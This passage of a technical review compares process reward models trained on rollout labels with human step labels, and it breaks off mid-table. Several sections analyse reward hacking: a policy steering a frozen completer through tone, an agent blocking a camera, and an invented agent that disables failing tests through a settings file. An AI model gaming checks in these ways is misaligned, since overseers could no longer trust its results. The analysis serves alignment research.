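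| Lets the AI finish the task for real and uses the result | The method is now ordinary reinforcement learning |

When a policy completes its own partial solutions, as PaLM 2 did for Snell and colleagues, rollout labelling amounts to having the AI finish the task in a simulator. The simulator is perfect in mathematics because the written solution is all there is to simulate. Using a separate model to complete the solutions, as *Math-Shepherd* does, is closer to having an overseer finish the task. Both kinds of rollout label come from the result of an actual attempt, not from a prediction made in advance.

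### Several meanings of "process-based"

Safety researchers and PRM developers use similar words for different things, which has confused even specialists. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, writes in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023) that he needed many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to work out what Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, meant by the term.

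Byrnes first understood process-based supervision to mean that people can see what an AI system is doing because it prints its reasoning in steps. But each printed step is itself the outcome of computation that nobody has read, so calling this process-based seemed to him "almost a shell game".

Karnofsky used the term differently, to describe a system that may think for five hours in a way nobody can follow, provided it cannot act on the world in that time. The system then proposes a step. An auditor sometimes assesses the proposal before anyone carries it out, and training on that assessment affects only the thinking since the previous step. The safety comes from never passing a training signal through real actions and their consequences.

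Byrnes recognised this idea in *MONA*, but was puzzled that the paper listed "process supervision" as an alternative with its own shortcomings. In the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, confirmed that it was the same idea and said that one aim of the paper was to distinguish it from other things called process supervision. He also pointed out that developers can use process-based feedback and still pass rewards back to earlier steps, as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

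| Source | What the supervision requires | Do rollout labels qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | Feedback on every reasoning step | Yes |
| Ought | A breakdown of the task that people understand, and direct supervision of the reasoning steps | No |
| Karnofsky, as Byrnes explains him | Assessment of a proposed step before anyone carries it out | No, though rollouts in a closed mathematics problem do not act on the world |
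| Farquhar and colleagues | Approval that does not depend on observed consequences, and separate optimisation of each step | No |

Part of the disagreement over whether training PRMs on rollouts counts as process supervision is therefore about how to define the term. But experiments can test the claim that outcome-based step rewards bring back multi-step reward hacking.

### Experiments with different sources of approval

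Farquhar and colleagues tested a form of approval that resembles a rollout label. A frozen model, which training does not update, finished the task from the current step, and its final reward became the approval for that step. The policy still learned one step at a time.

In the first of the task's two steps, the policy had to leave out a fact that would help earn the final reward. It learned to convey the fact through the tone of its writing, and the frozen model's decisions reflected the fact. When the researchers changed only this fact in the problem, performance changed, which showed that the information was getting through. They did not find this dependence when the approval came from a language model that read only the first step.

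Optimising one step at a time had removed the policy's incentive to coordinate with its own later steps. But the policy still got credit for what the frozen model did, so training favoured text that led the frozen model to complete the hack. This is direct evidence against treating rollout-based step rewards as safe. However, it comes from one short task built to make a hack possible, so it is weak evidence of how often such hacks would arise elsewhere.

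*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines another source of approval in a small simulated world from the original paper. An agent on a four-by-four grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns a point per box, so it can earn two points by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other into the hole, and then pushing in the blocking box.

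In the original experiment, the approval came from the value function of a policy that pushes in only one box. It therefore predicted how an attempt would go, which is also what soft rollout labels estimate. But a policy that never pushes in a second box gains nothing from a blocked camera, so this value function gives the agent no reason to block it. A value function can serve as safe approval if it belongs to a policy that behaves as intended.

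Heath replaced this exact approval with two simple classifiers trained on sampled attempts. One predicts the probability that an attempt will end in the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it will end in a hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

| Training | Attempts with the hack | Attempts with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
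| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary reinforcement learning and exact approval come from data the MONA team had released, so they confirm the published contrast, but Heath did not repeat the training. For learned approval, he trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. He notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The zero for learned approval is therefore weak evidence of safety.

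These classifiers also learned from how past attempts ended, but their training data identified hacks. Rollout labels have no category for hacks, so a hack that satisfies the answer checker counts as a success. Heath left approval based on rollouts to future work, so his results do not test the kind of label *Math-Shepherd* uses.

### How one-step training can still pursue the outcome

The result with the frozen model is what reinforcement learning theory would predict. A soft rollout label estimates $V^{\mu}$, the completer's chance of success after a step. Before the step, that chance is an average over the steps the completer might take next, and the best of those steps is at least as good as the average:

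$$V^{\mu}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\big[V^{\mu}(h+s)\big] \;\leq\; \max_{s} V^{\mu}(h+s)$$

If a policy takes the highest-value step and the completer then finishes the solution, they succeed at least as often as the completer would alone. The same reasoning applies at every later prefix, so a policy that always takes the highest-value step does at least as well as the completer over the whole solution. The policy doesn't need to look ahead, because the labels already reflect how often the completer succeeds after each step.

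Farquhar and colleagues prove this result for approval based on an expert policy's value. They also prove that if the value comes from an optimal policy, optimising one step at a time produces an optimal policy. They present these theorems as evidence that MONA can produce capable systems, but "optimal" here means optimal for the reward as written. If rollouts supply the value and the final check has a flaw, the same theorems describe a policy that learns to exploit the flaw.

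Rewarding progress does not avoid this, because advantage ranks the possible next steps in the same order as value.

Uesato and colleagues point out that a policy that maximises the score of a PRM trained on human-judged labels instead picks the step most likely to leave the solution so far free of mistakes.

A single fixed completer limits what the policy can learn. Developers can remove that limit by replacing the completer with the improved policy and relabeling. An invented example shows how relabeling can teach the policy a two-step hack.

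Suppose an AI agent has to repair a program, and an attempt succeeds if the program passes its tests. The agent can start by looking for the fault or by opening the settings file that controls which tests run. After looking for the fault, the first completer succeeds in 50% of its rollouts. After opening the settings file, it switches off the failing tests in 10% of rollouts, and these always succeed. In the other 90%, it returns to the repair and succeeds 30% of the time. The value of opening the file is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37.

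| Situation | Next step | Value with first completer | Value with new completer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Look for the fault | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Start | Open the settings file | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Settings file open | Switch off the failing tests | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Settings file open | Return to the repair | 0.30 | 0.40 |

In the first round, the policy learns to start by looking for the fault. But in some training attempts it will still open the settings file, and from there the highest-value step is to switch off the tests, so it learns to do that too. When this policy becomes the new completer, every rollout after opening the file succeeds, and opening the file gets a label of 1. The second round then teaches the policy to open the file at the start.

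The policy learned a plan in which the first step is useful only because of the second, even though neither round passed a reward from one step back to an earlier one. The new labels gave the first step credit instead. If developers keep refreshing the completer until no other step has a higher value than the policy's own choice, the resulting policy is optimal at passing the check, which is also the aim of ordinary reinforcement learning.

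The argument assumes exact values and a policy that always finds the best step. A trained PRM makes errors, so improvement is not guaranteed, and the policy may learn to exploit those errors. Developers still have a reason to refresh their labels, since Math-Shepherd reports that its PRM became less useful once training had improved the policy.

### Whether the objection applies to mathematics

Defenders of rollout labels can reply that in a closed mathematics problem a rollout is only text. The completer writes a solution, and a program compares the answer with the key. There is no user to manipulate or camera to block. By Karnofsky's standard, the whole solution is thinking done before any action.

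This is a good answer to the tampering argument as it applies to *Math-Shepherd*. It does not address unsound reasoning that earns credit for a right answer, as in the masks solution. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems. They think developers can probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it does catastrophic harm.

The reply is weaker for agents that use tools. Their rollouts may run programs, change files or send messages, and a step's label depends on what those actions achieve. Running the rollouts in a simulator helps, because steps cannot earn better labels through real-world features that the simulator lacks. But a flaw in the simulator's check will still affect the labels.

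A check can also fail without any contact with the outside world. Suppose a developer had used rollouts to label the test-writing step in the programming experiment. Nearly every rollout that followed a suite of ten identical, trivial tests would pass, so the suite would get a soft label close to 1. A thorough suite would get a lower label because it is harder to pass. The labels would teach the hack even if the policy optimised only one step at a time. The overseer in the actual experiment did not assess coverage, but it gave trivial tests no extra approval, which was enough to prevent the hack.

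An answer key for a mathematics problem is harder to manipulate because the policy does not write it. The objection is therefore strongest where the policy can influence the standard used to judge its work.

### Fixed completers and human forecasts

Another reply is that a frozen completer limits what the labels can reward. In the program repair example, a completer that never switched off the tests would give the agent no reason to open the settings file. A member of the MONA project described a training method built on this idea in a comment on the post. A strong model writes part of the reasoning, a weaker frozen model finishes the task, and the strong model receives the resulting reward. The strong model would have to write reasoning that the weaker model could use, which should make the reasoning easier to follow.

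The same commenter warned that the strong model might manipulate the weaker one into a multi-step hack. This happened with the frozen model in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment. Freezing a completer prevents it from learning new hacks, but not from completing one that the policy has set up. A weaker completer may complete fewer hacks, but its labels are also less accurate.

A deeper objection is that human forecasts also come from past outcomes. A teacher approves of factoring an equation because factoring has worked before. A trained PRM likewise learned from earlier rollouts, and it scores a new step without seeing what follows. Both judgments are predictions when the reward is given. MONA also allows some observation. In the discussion of the post, Shah said he would let the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, to avoid simple errors.

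This objection shows that the line between judgement and outcome is less sharp than the safety position suggests, but an important difference remains. A PRM trained on rollouts learns to predict the result of one check, so if the check accepts a hack, an accurate PRM gives the hack a high score. Someone who reads the step can reject it for a reason the check does not record, such as that switching off a test does not repair a program.

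A human forecaster loses this advantage when asked only to predict the check's result. Farquhar and colleagues make this point about prediction markets, where traders could foresee that a hack would earn a high reward and bid accordingly without disclosing it. The source of a label therefore matters mainly because it determines whether anyone can refuse credit for the wrong kind of success.

How quickly the labels change also matters. A judge has little in its general experience about tricks the policy learned recently. A refreshed completer can already perform them, so its labels will reward the steps that lead to them.

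### What the restriction costs

A policy trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained to maximise it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because an overseer would not have approved it in advance.

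Byrnes thinks the loss of capability would be much greater than this, and might leave a system unable to do anything significant. He imagines an AI system designing an aeroplane that proposes asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers the steel in its bolts. Even if this is exactly the right question, an auditor who has not followed the whole project cannot distinguish it from thousands of similar but useless ones, so training cannot teach the system to ask it. In a 2025 comment on his post *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he says he rules out MONA mainly for this kind of reason. He also doubts that training for short-term approval would reliably produce a system with only short-term aims.

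Farquhar and colleagues are more optimistic because evaluating a plan is usually easier than producing one. An overseer can recognise a good step that they couldn't have thought of themselves. Byrnes bases his argument on a kind of future AI that learns somewhat like a brain, and he cautions that the argument may not apply to language models.

Rollouts avoid the auditor's problem in mathematics, since a completer can reach the right answer from an odd-looking step even if no judge would have seen why the step works. But they give low scores to valid steps that the completer cannot follow through, like the laborious method in the counting problem.

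## How far rollout labels agree with human judgement of the same step

Rollout labels disagree with human judgement when a correct step gets a low label or a wrong step gets a high one. Zhang and colleagues attribute both errors to the completer, which can fail after a correct step and succeed after a wrong one. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* calls the first error a false negative and the second a false positive.

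A false positive can arise because the completer repairs the mistake or because the mistake does not affect the answer. In the counting problem, three of the eight rollouts corrected 201 multiples of 5 to 200. Uesato and colleagues print a solution of the second kind, about a boat that takes on two litres of water for every ten feet rowed. One line gives the leak as 0.2 litres for every ten feet, which is the figure for a single foot, and a judge marked that line wrong. The solution still reached the right answer, 16 litres, and a completer starting from that line would probably do the same.

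### Why more rollouts can make hard labels worse

If the completer succeeds from a step at rate *V*, the step gets a good hard label with probability 1 − (1 − *V*)<sup>N</sup>. The first three rows of the table give this probability for three success rates. The last row applies the formula to an invented dataset in which three quarters of the steps are right and have a success rate of 0.3, while the rest are wrong and have a success rate of 0.1.

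| | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good label when *V* = 0.02 | 8% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| Good label when *V* = 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| Good label when *V* = 0.3 | 76% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Labels in the invented dataset that match a perfect judge | 73% | 81% | 79% | 75% |

Up to about eight rollouts per step, adding more mostly fixes the labels of correct steps whose earlier rollouts failed by chance. Beyond that, it mostly gives wrong steps more chances to be labelled correct. At 64 rollouts, nearly every step is labelled correct, so agreement with human judgement falls to 75%, which a developer could get by labelling every step correct without running any rollouts.

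Math-Shepherd reports this pattern in its check of 160 human-annotated steps. Agreement for hard labels peaked at 86% with four rollouts and declined with more, which the paper attributes to false positives. The peak probably came so early because the completer, LLaMA2-70B, rarely fails from a correct step in a grade-school problem, so a few rollouts are enough to confirm the correct steps.

Soft labels moved closer to the human ones as N grew. A soft label converges to the success rate, so in the invented dataset right steps would end near 0.3 and wrong steps near 0.1. Right steps would correctly score higher than wrong ones, but neither would approach the 1 or 0 that a judge would give. A fixed cut-off cannot reliably separate the two, because a right step in a hard problem may have a lower success rate than a wrong step in an easy one.

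Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, ran into this difficulty with problems that include images. They worked with a public dataset of 3.17 million steps, each labelled from 16 rollouts, in which only 3.57% of the steps had a bad hard label. They suspected that many good labels resting on one or two successes were false positives. To measure how little such a label shows, they computed the chance that the true success rate lies below some threshold τ after *k* successes in N rollouts:

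$$\Pr(V < \tau \mid k) = I_\tau(a + k,\; b + N - k)$$

Here *I* is the regularised incomplete beta function, and *a* and *b* describe how success rates are spread across steps. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand (*a* = *b* = 1), the chance that the true rate is below 0.25 is 95% after one success in 16 rollouts, 43% after four and about 1% after eight, although the hard label is the same in all three cases.

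When Li and colleagues required at least two successful rollouts to label a step good, the F1 of one trained model on a human-marked benchmark fell from 65.1 to 64.3. Requiring three lowered it to 63.0, and soft labels gave 61.5. They argue that few successes can mean either a wrong step that the completer recovered from or a right step in a hard problem, and that a stricter rule mislabels the right steps.

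### Dependence on the completer

A stronger completer should produce fewer false negatives, because it can reach the right answer from more of the correct steps. The evidence for this in *Math-Shepherd* is weaker than it appears. With four rollouts, a 13-billion-parameter completer agreed with the human annotations on 85% of steps and a 70-billion-parameter one on 86%, a difference of one or two steps out of 160. The larger completer's advantage was clearer in the cross-entropy loss, which also accounts for how far each label is from the human one.

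Familiarity with the questions mattered more. The team trained one version of the 70-billion-parameter completer on the GSM8K training set, and another on the same set without the questions that the 160 steps came from. The second version's labels were much further from the human ones. The team concluded that a completer should learn the questions before it labels their steps. This is easier for an old dataset with worked solutions than for new problems, where automatic labels would be most useful. Too much training on the questions could also make the labels less reliable, because a completer that has memorised an answer can write it down even after a wrong step.

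Bigger completers were no better on harder material. *Noise-aware Learning* used seven completers from the Qwen2.5 family to make hard labels for test steps from PRM800K, then compared these with the human labels. The last column gives the agreement after a correction explained below.

| Completer | Agreement with human labels | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 65.5% | 66.9% |
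| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 66.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.0% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1% | 66.7% |

All seven figures before correction are far below the 86% from GSM8K. The model with 32 billion parameters did worse than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

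*SCAN* offers an explanation based on estimates of how often each completer solves a question from scratch. On questions that a completer seldom solved, it tended to place the first error too early, because it failed even from correct prefixes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the most capable model the paper discusses, placed the first error too late mainly on questions that it usually solved, because it could recover from the mistake. A stronger completer therefore places the first error too early less often, but too late more often. *SCAN* concludes that labels are best when the completer's ability suits the difficulty of the question.

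### Completers that correct themselves

Many recent models revise their earlier mistakes within the same rollout, which inflates the labels of the mistaken steps. To reduce this inflation, the correction in the table uses a second language model, which checks every successful rollout for a later step that explicitly revises or contradicts the step being labelled. If it finds one, the rollout counts as a failure for the labelled step. In the counting problem, the three rollouts that recalculated the multiples of 5 would become failures if the second model detected the change, and the wrong step's hard label would drop from 1 to 0.

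The correction can only change good labels to bad ones, so agreement rises only if more of the relabelled steps were wrong than right. Agreement rose by 3.6 to 7.2 percentage points for the three general-purpose completers and by 1.4 to 2.8 points for the four mathematics models. Afterwards, all seven were within three points of each other. Explicit self-correction thus seems to explain most of the difference between completers, but not most of the disagreement with people, since almost a third of the labels still did not match human judgement.

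The method cannot correct some of the remaining errors. No later step revises the line about the leaking boat, so its rollouts would still count as successes. False negatives also remain, because nothing in a failed rollout shows whether the step before it was sound. The correction also makes the labels depend on a language model's understanding of the text, as well as on the answer key.

*Noise-aware Learning* used the PRM itself to correct the remaining errors. After training on the labels from the first correction, the PRM scored the same steps. Where its score differed from the label by more than a set threshold, the score replaced the label, and the PRM was trained again. This process was repeated three times, with the threshold lowered from 0.3 to 0.1. The resulting PRM reached an F1 of 57.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 44.3 after the first correction alone and 30.4 with the original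 labels. The method works only if the PRM's judgements are more accurate than the labels it learned from, which is plausible given how often outcome-trained networks recognise sound steps. A mistake that both the PRM and the rollouts miss would stay in the data.

### Measuring and reducing the noise in whole solutions

A stricter test is whether rollouts find the first error in a solution. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step or found none. *SCAN* drew eight rollouts per step from these solutions and took the first step with no successful rollouts as the predicted error. The prediction was wrong for 51.8% of solutions when Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated the rollouts, and for 56.2% when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did.

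One wrong label can make a whole solution count as mislabelled, so these rates look worse than the step-level figures. If a tenth of all step labels were wrong at random, 52% of seven-step solutions would contain at least one wrong label.

SCAN reduces the noise partly by choosing what to label. It keeps questions that the completer usually solves. For these, it treats solutions with a right answer as correct throughout, without spending rollouts on them, and labels the steps only of solutions with a wrong answer. It then softens the labels close to the predicted error, because a completer that misses the true error usually overshoots by only a step or two. From two steps before the predicted error onwards, the label becomes

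$$\hat{y}_t = \min\!\left(\frac{c_t}{SC(q)},\; 1\right)$$

where $c_t$ is the success rate after the step and *SC*(*q*) is the completer's success rate from the bare question. Sun, Du and colleagues used a similar ratio as a pass mark. Here it becomes the label itself, so the wrong step in the counting problem would get 0.5 instead of 1.

With these measures, the noise rate fell to 29.4% for the Qwen completer and 19.1% for the Llama one. Some of the reduction probably comes from leaving out difficult questions, so the cleaner dataset is also less informative about the problems where mistakes are most common.

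Li and colleagues likewise selected data instead of repairing it. They favoured solutions that mixed good and bad labels and whose good labels came from many successful rollouts. One model trained on the top tenth of solutions reached an F1 of 65.5, compared with 65.1 for the full dataset and 62.9 for a random tenth. A second model needed the top quarter to match the full dataset. Selecting a quarter of the data only for reliable good labels gave 62.8, below the 63.4 from a random quarter, because a PRM also needs examples of mistakes. These results suggest that much of a large rollout-labelled dataset adds little, but they are only indirect evidence about noise, since Li and colleagues did not measure how often their labels disagree with people's.

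### Human labels by the same standard

All these comparisons treat the human label as correct, but human labels can be wrong even on grade-school arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues removed the work of four judges who had supplied about a fifth of the training data, and who had typically made mistakes in the disputed cases.

The judges agreed less often on right-answer solutions, so the trace error, the share of those solutions that contain a wrong step, is uncertain. The team estimated it at 19.8% for one policy it had trained by reinforcement learning on final answers. The estimate falls to 7.9% if two judges must both find a fault and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. Lightman and colleagues admitted judges to the main phase of PRM800K if they agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

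People find solutions to harder problems more difficult to judge. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, but the annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three experts examined each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, and discarded the solution if no three gave the same verdict. The table covers only the solutions the team kept.

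| Source of problems | First three experts agreed, solutions with an error | First three experts agreed, solutions without an error | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Agreeing on an error is demanding, because the experts had to choose the same step. Even so, the first three experts were unanimous on about two thirds of all the solutions that were kept, so each of them must have matched the final verdict at least that often. The rollout labels in SCAN's test matched it on fewer than half. Disagreement among the experts cannot explain much of this gap, because the team had already discarded the solutions on which they could not agree.

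Human labels also depend on conventions, such as whether a neutral step counts as right or wrong. Lightman and colleagues' PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems when neutral steps counted as right and 77.4% when they counted as wrong, so the convention made little difference to choosing answers. It could have a larger effect on the measured rate of agreement between rollouts and people, because switching conventions would change the human label of every neutral step.

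Another convention concerns how to label steps after the first error. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that finds *x* = 2 when the true value is 3, and then applies valid algebra to the wrong number. A judge could call the later steps valid because the algebra is right, or wrong because they rely on an incorrect value. Zheng and colleagues avoided the question by asking only where the first error was, and Zhang and colleagues removed the later steps from their rollout-labelled data.

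These conventions work less well when a solution corrects itself. If the next line goes back and changes *x* to 3, most readers would call that line correct and helpful. Under the rule that Uesato and colleagues used, it would still count as incorrect because an earlier step was wrong. Rollouts from that line would mostly succeed, so here the rollout label would be closer to ordinary judgement than the human-derived one.

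### Which disagreements are noise

Whether a mismatch counts as noise depends on what would make it go away.

| Disagreement | What would remove it | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| All eight rollouts fail after a right step that succeeds one time in ten | More rollouts | Noise in the rollout label |
| The completer can never finish from a right step | A stronger completer | A true statement about the completer, but a wrong verdict on the step |
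| The completer repairs a wrong step | Someone who reads the rollouts | Correct answers to two questions |
| A wrong step has no effect on the final answer | Someone who reads the step | Correct answers to two questions |
| A careless judge rejects a sound step | More judges | Noise in the human label |

*Noise-aware Learning* treats correctness as a property of the step that should not vary with the completer, so it counts every row but the last as noise in the rollout label. Sun, Li and colleagues set out to estimate value, so they would count only the first row as noise.

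The published rates do not separate these causes. On PRM800K, for example, the disagreements that remained after the correction could come from unlucky samples, solution routes too hard for the completer to finish, completions that fixed an error without saying so, or mistakes by the human labellers.

A solution with a right answer is itself a successful continuation from each of its own prefixes. Any completer that could write it therefore has a success rate above zero at every step, and with enough rollouts every hard label will be good. If experts have marked one of those steps wrong, more sampling makes the mismatch more certain, and a stronger completer does not help. SCAN lists this as an error it cannot remove, and its method builds the error in by treating every step of a right-answer solution as correct. The last column of the experts' table shows that they marked a step wrong in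 3.5% of right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems and in 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems.

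## How the trained models compare at finding errors and at choosing answers

Wrong labels matter less if the trained model does not reproduce them. A network trained on hundreds of thousands of noisy labels may still learn what most correct steps have in common. PRMs trained on rollout labels do badly at finding errors on ProcessBench but comparatively well at choosing answers in best-of-N selection.

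### One base model, four sets of labels

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on four datasets. Two had rollout labels: the public Math-Shepherd data and a larger set the team built from newer models' solutions. The third used the same solutions as the larger set, but a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, checked each step. The fourth was PRM800K, which has human labels.

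For the best-of-8 test, a Qwen model generated eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks. Each PRM picked the solution whose step scores had the highest product.

| Labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
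| None (majority voting) | – | – | 66.2% |

In the first three rows, the better a PRM was at finding errors, the worse it was at choosing answers. No PRM beat majority voting, although 74.7% of problems had at least one correct solution among the eight.

The ProcessBench average hides a large effect of difficulty:

| Problems | Human labels | Judge-model labels | Rollout labels (860,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
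| GSM8K | 68.2 | 60.9 | 74.0 |
| MATH | 62.6 | 49.5 | 47.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 50.7 | 39.4 | 19.4 |
| Omni-MATH | 44.3 | 36.1 | 19.8 |

Rollout labels gave the best result on grade-school problems and by far the worst on olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on rollout labels found the first error in 12.7% of flawed solutions and accepted only 41.3% of the flawless ones. The PRM trained on human labels accepted 87.3% of the flawless ones, although all its training problems came from MATH. A value function could behave like the rollout-trained PRM, because completers often fail on hard problems even from a correct prefix, and the labels then train the PRM to give such prefixes low scores.

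The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data had the opposite fault, accepting 93.8% of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions but finding only 7.4% of the errors.

In a separate experiment, the team raised the number of successful rollouts a step needed to be labelled good, starting from one in eight. Performance on both tests fell as this number rose.

### Why the order reverses

The team's explanation begins with solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. The experts who marked ProcessBench found that these are common on hard problems, and Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they annotated solutions from their own policy. Best-of-N selection is scored only on the final answer, so a PRM gets full credit for picking such a solution, whereas accepting it on ProcessBench counts as a failure.

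Suppose one solution contains a wrong step but ends with the right answer, while another contains a subtle mistake and ends with the wrong answer. A PRM that detects the wrong step but misses the subtle mistake will pick the second solution and get no credit. A PRM that mainly predicts whether the final answer is correct may pick the first.

This mechanism is plausible, but the difference is small. Minerva Math alone accounts for about two thirds of the one-point gap between the PRM trained on human labels and the one trained on the larger rollout set. Without that benchmark, the gap is about 0.4 points. The scoring rule matters as much as the labels. Ranking each solution by its lowest step score instead of the product of its step scores raised the result for the PRM trained on human labels from 64.9% to 65.6%.

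A PRM can also be better at finding errors without being worse at choosing answers. The team's released 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained only on solutions where rollouts and a judge model agreed about the error, beat all four PRMs on both tests, scoring 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8 selection.

In a comparison of two 72-billion-parameter reward models, the outcome reward model (ORM) chose answers about as well as the process reward model (PRM), but it was much worse at finding errors. The ORM scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, about half the PRM's 78.3. In best-of-8 selection, the ORM reached 68.9% and the PRM 69.3%. With 64 solutions per problem and a slightly different set of benchmarks, the ORM was ahead, at 60.5% against 59.2%. The team also used the PRM to choose among eight candidates at every step while a weaker policy wrote its solutions. This gave 66.6%, compared with 66.5%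 when the ORM chose among eight finished solutions.

### Signs of outcome-like behaviour

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs that existing PRMs respond mainly to the final answer. Four public models gave the final step their lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance in an eight-step solution. Because the final step usually states the answer, the team concluded that these PRMs had shifted towards assessing outcomes.

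That evidence is suggestive at best. Two of the four models get their step scores from an ORM, not from rollouts. A PRM that estimates the probability that all steps so far are correct should also give its lowest score late in a solution, because that probability can only fall as the solution goes on.

If the scores are forecasts, the last step's score should also be the best guide to the whole solution. This held for the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data, which reached 65.4% in best-of-8 selection with the last score, 64.9% with the lowest and 64.3% with the product. But three other public PRMs trained with the Math-Shepherd method did better with the product or the lowest score. When a larger policy generated the solutions, the last score was not the best choice for any of the four PRMs.

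The most informative test uses the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer and a wrong step. Averaged over the four sources of problems, the PRM trained on PRM800K found the error in 38.2% of these solutions, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd data found it in 3.8%. Only seven of the solutions come from GSM8K, which distorts the average. Across all 521, the two PRMs found the error in about 174 and 19 solutions, respectively.

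This gap could simply mean that the Math-Shepherd data produced a PRM that rarely finds any error. Removing these 521 solutions from the published totals gives the rate for solutions with a wrong answer, which makes it possible to check:

| Problems | Human labels, wrong answer | Human labels, right answer | Math-Shepherd data, wrong answer | Math-Shepherd data, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
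| MATH | 48% | 50% | 21% | 10% |
| OlympiadBench | 37% | 32% | 8% | 4% |
| Omni-MATH | 31% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

The PRM trained on human labels found errors nearly as often when the final answer was right as when it was wrong. The PRM trained on rollout labels found them about half as often or less when the answer was right. This difference is expected, because an error that doesn't make the answer wrong tends to get a good rollout label. The last column is based on only 19 detections, but the drop appears at all three difficulty levels.

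### Outcome labels that taught a model to check steps

The strongest counter-evidence comes from Uesato and colleagues, who found in 2022 that their ORM agreed with human step labels more often than with outcome labels (85% against 77%). The test covered 913 steps in 162 solutions.

A perfect value function would also show some of this gap. Suppose a six-step solution first goes wrong at step five. The human labels are "correct" for the first four steps and "incorrect" for the last two, while the outcome labels are "incorrect" for all six. The value function might stay high for four steps and then fall, which would match the human labels on every step but the outcome labels on only the last two.

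But the team found a similar result for the final step alone, where there is nothing left to forecast. This supports their view that the network had learned to check the steps.

The ORM also selected solutions with better reasoning. Among solutions with a right answer, the share with a wrong step was 11.4% under majority voting and 4.4% when the ORM chose from 96 samples. A perfect predictor of whether the final answer is right would score all the solutions in this group equally, so it would not favor those with sound reasoning. The PRM trained on human labels reached 3.5%, but the judges disagreed too often for the difference from the ORM to mean much.

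The team warned that its result might not hold where wrong steps often lead to right answers. This matters within mathematics too, because such solutions are rare on GSM8K, the dataset used in 2022, and common on olympiad problems. The Qwen team's results fit the warning. On GSM8K, models trained on rollout labels did better than models trained on human labels, but on olympiad problems they scored less than half as well.

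More recent work also shows that models trained on plain outcome labels can match or beat those trained on rollout labels at finding errors. Nikulkov trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on mathematics solutions labelled only by their final answers, with extra terms in the loss that pulled the score after each token towards the score at the end. The model reached an F1 of 44.9 on ProcessBench, while two PRMs of the same size, also built on Llama 3.1 but trained with rollout labels, scored 28.4 and 26.6.

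If networks learned much more about steps from rollouts than from outcomes, the ranking should have been reversed. But the comparison is loose because the models learned from different solutions and Nikulkov used the GSM8K part of ProcessBench to choose how to turn scores into verdicts. The training data clearly matter, since the same method scored only 23.7 after training on general preference data.

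### OpenAI's earlier comparison of step and outcome labels

The best-known result in favour of human step labels concerns choosing answers. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues' large PRM picked correct solutions to 78.2% of 500 MATH test problems. It did much better than their ORM and majority voting, and its lead grew as it had more solutions to choose from. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 solutions each, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

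The two reward models had learned from very different data. The ORM's training set was about ten times as large and contained randomly sampled solutions, while most solutions in the PRM's set were convincing failures. To isolate the effect of the labels, the team ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM stood in for human judges. They labelled identical sets of solutions in three ways and trained small reward models on each:

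| Label | Locates the error | Can reject a right answer with bad reasoning |
|---|---|---|
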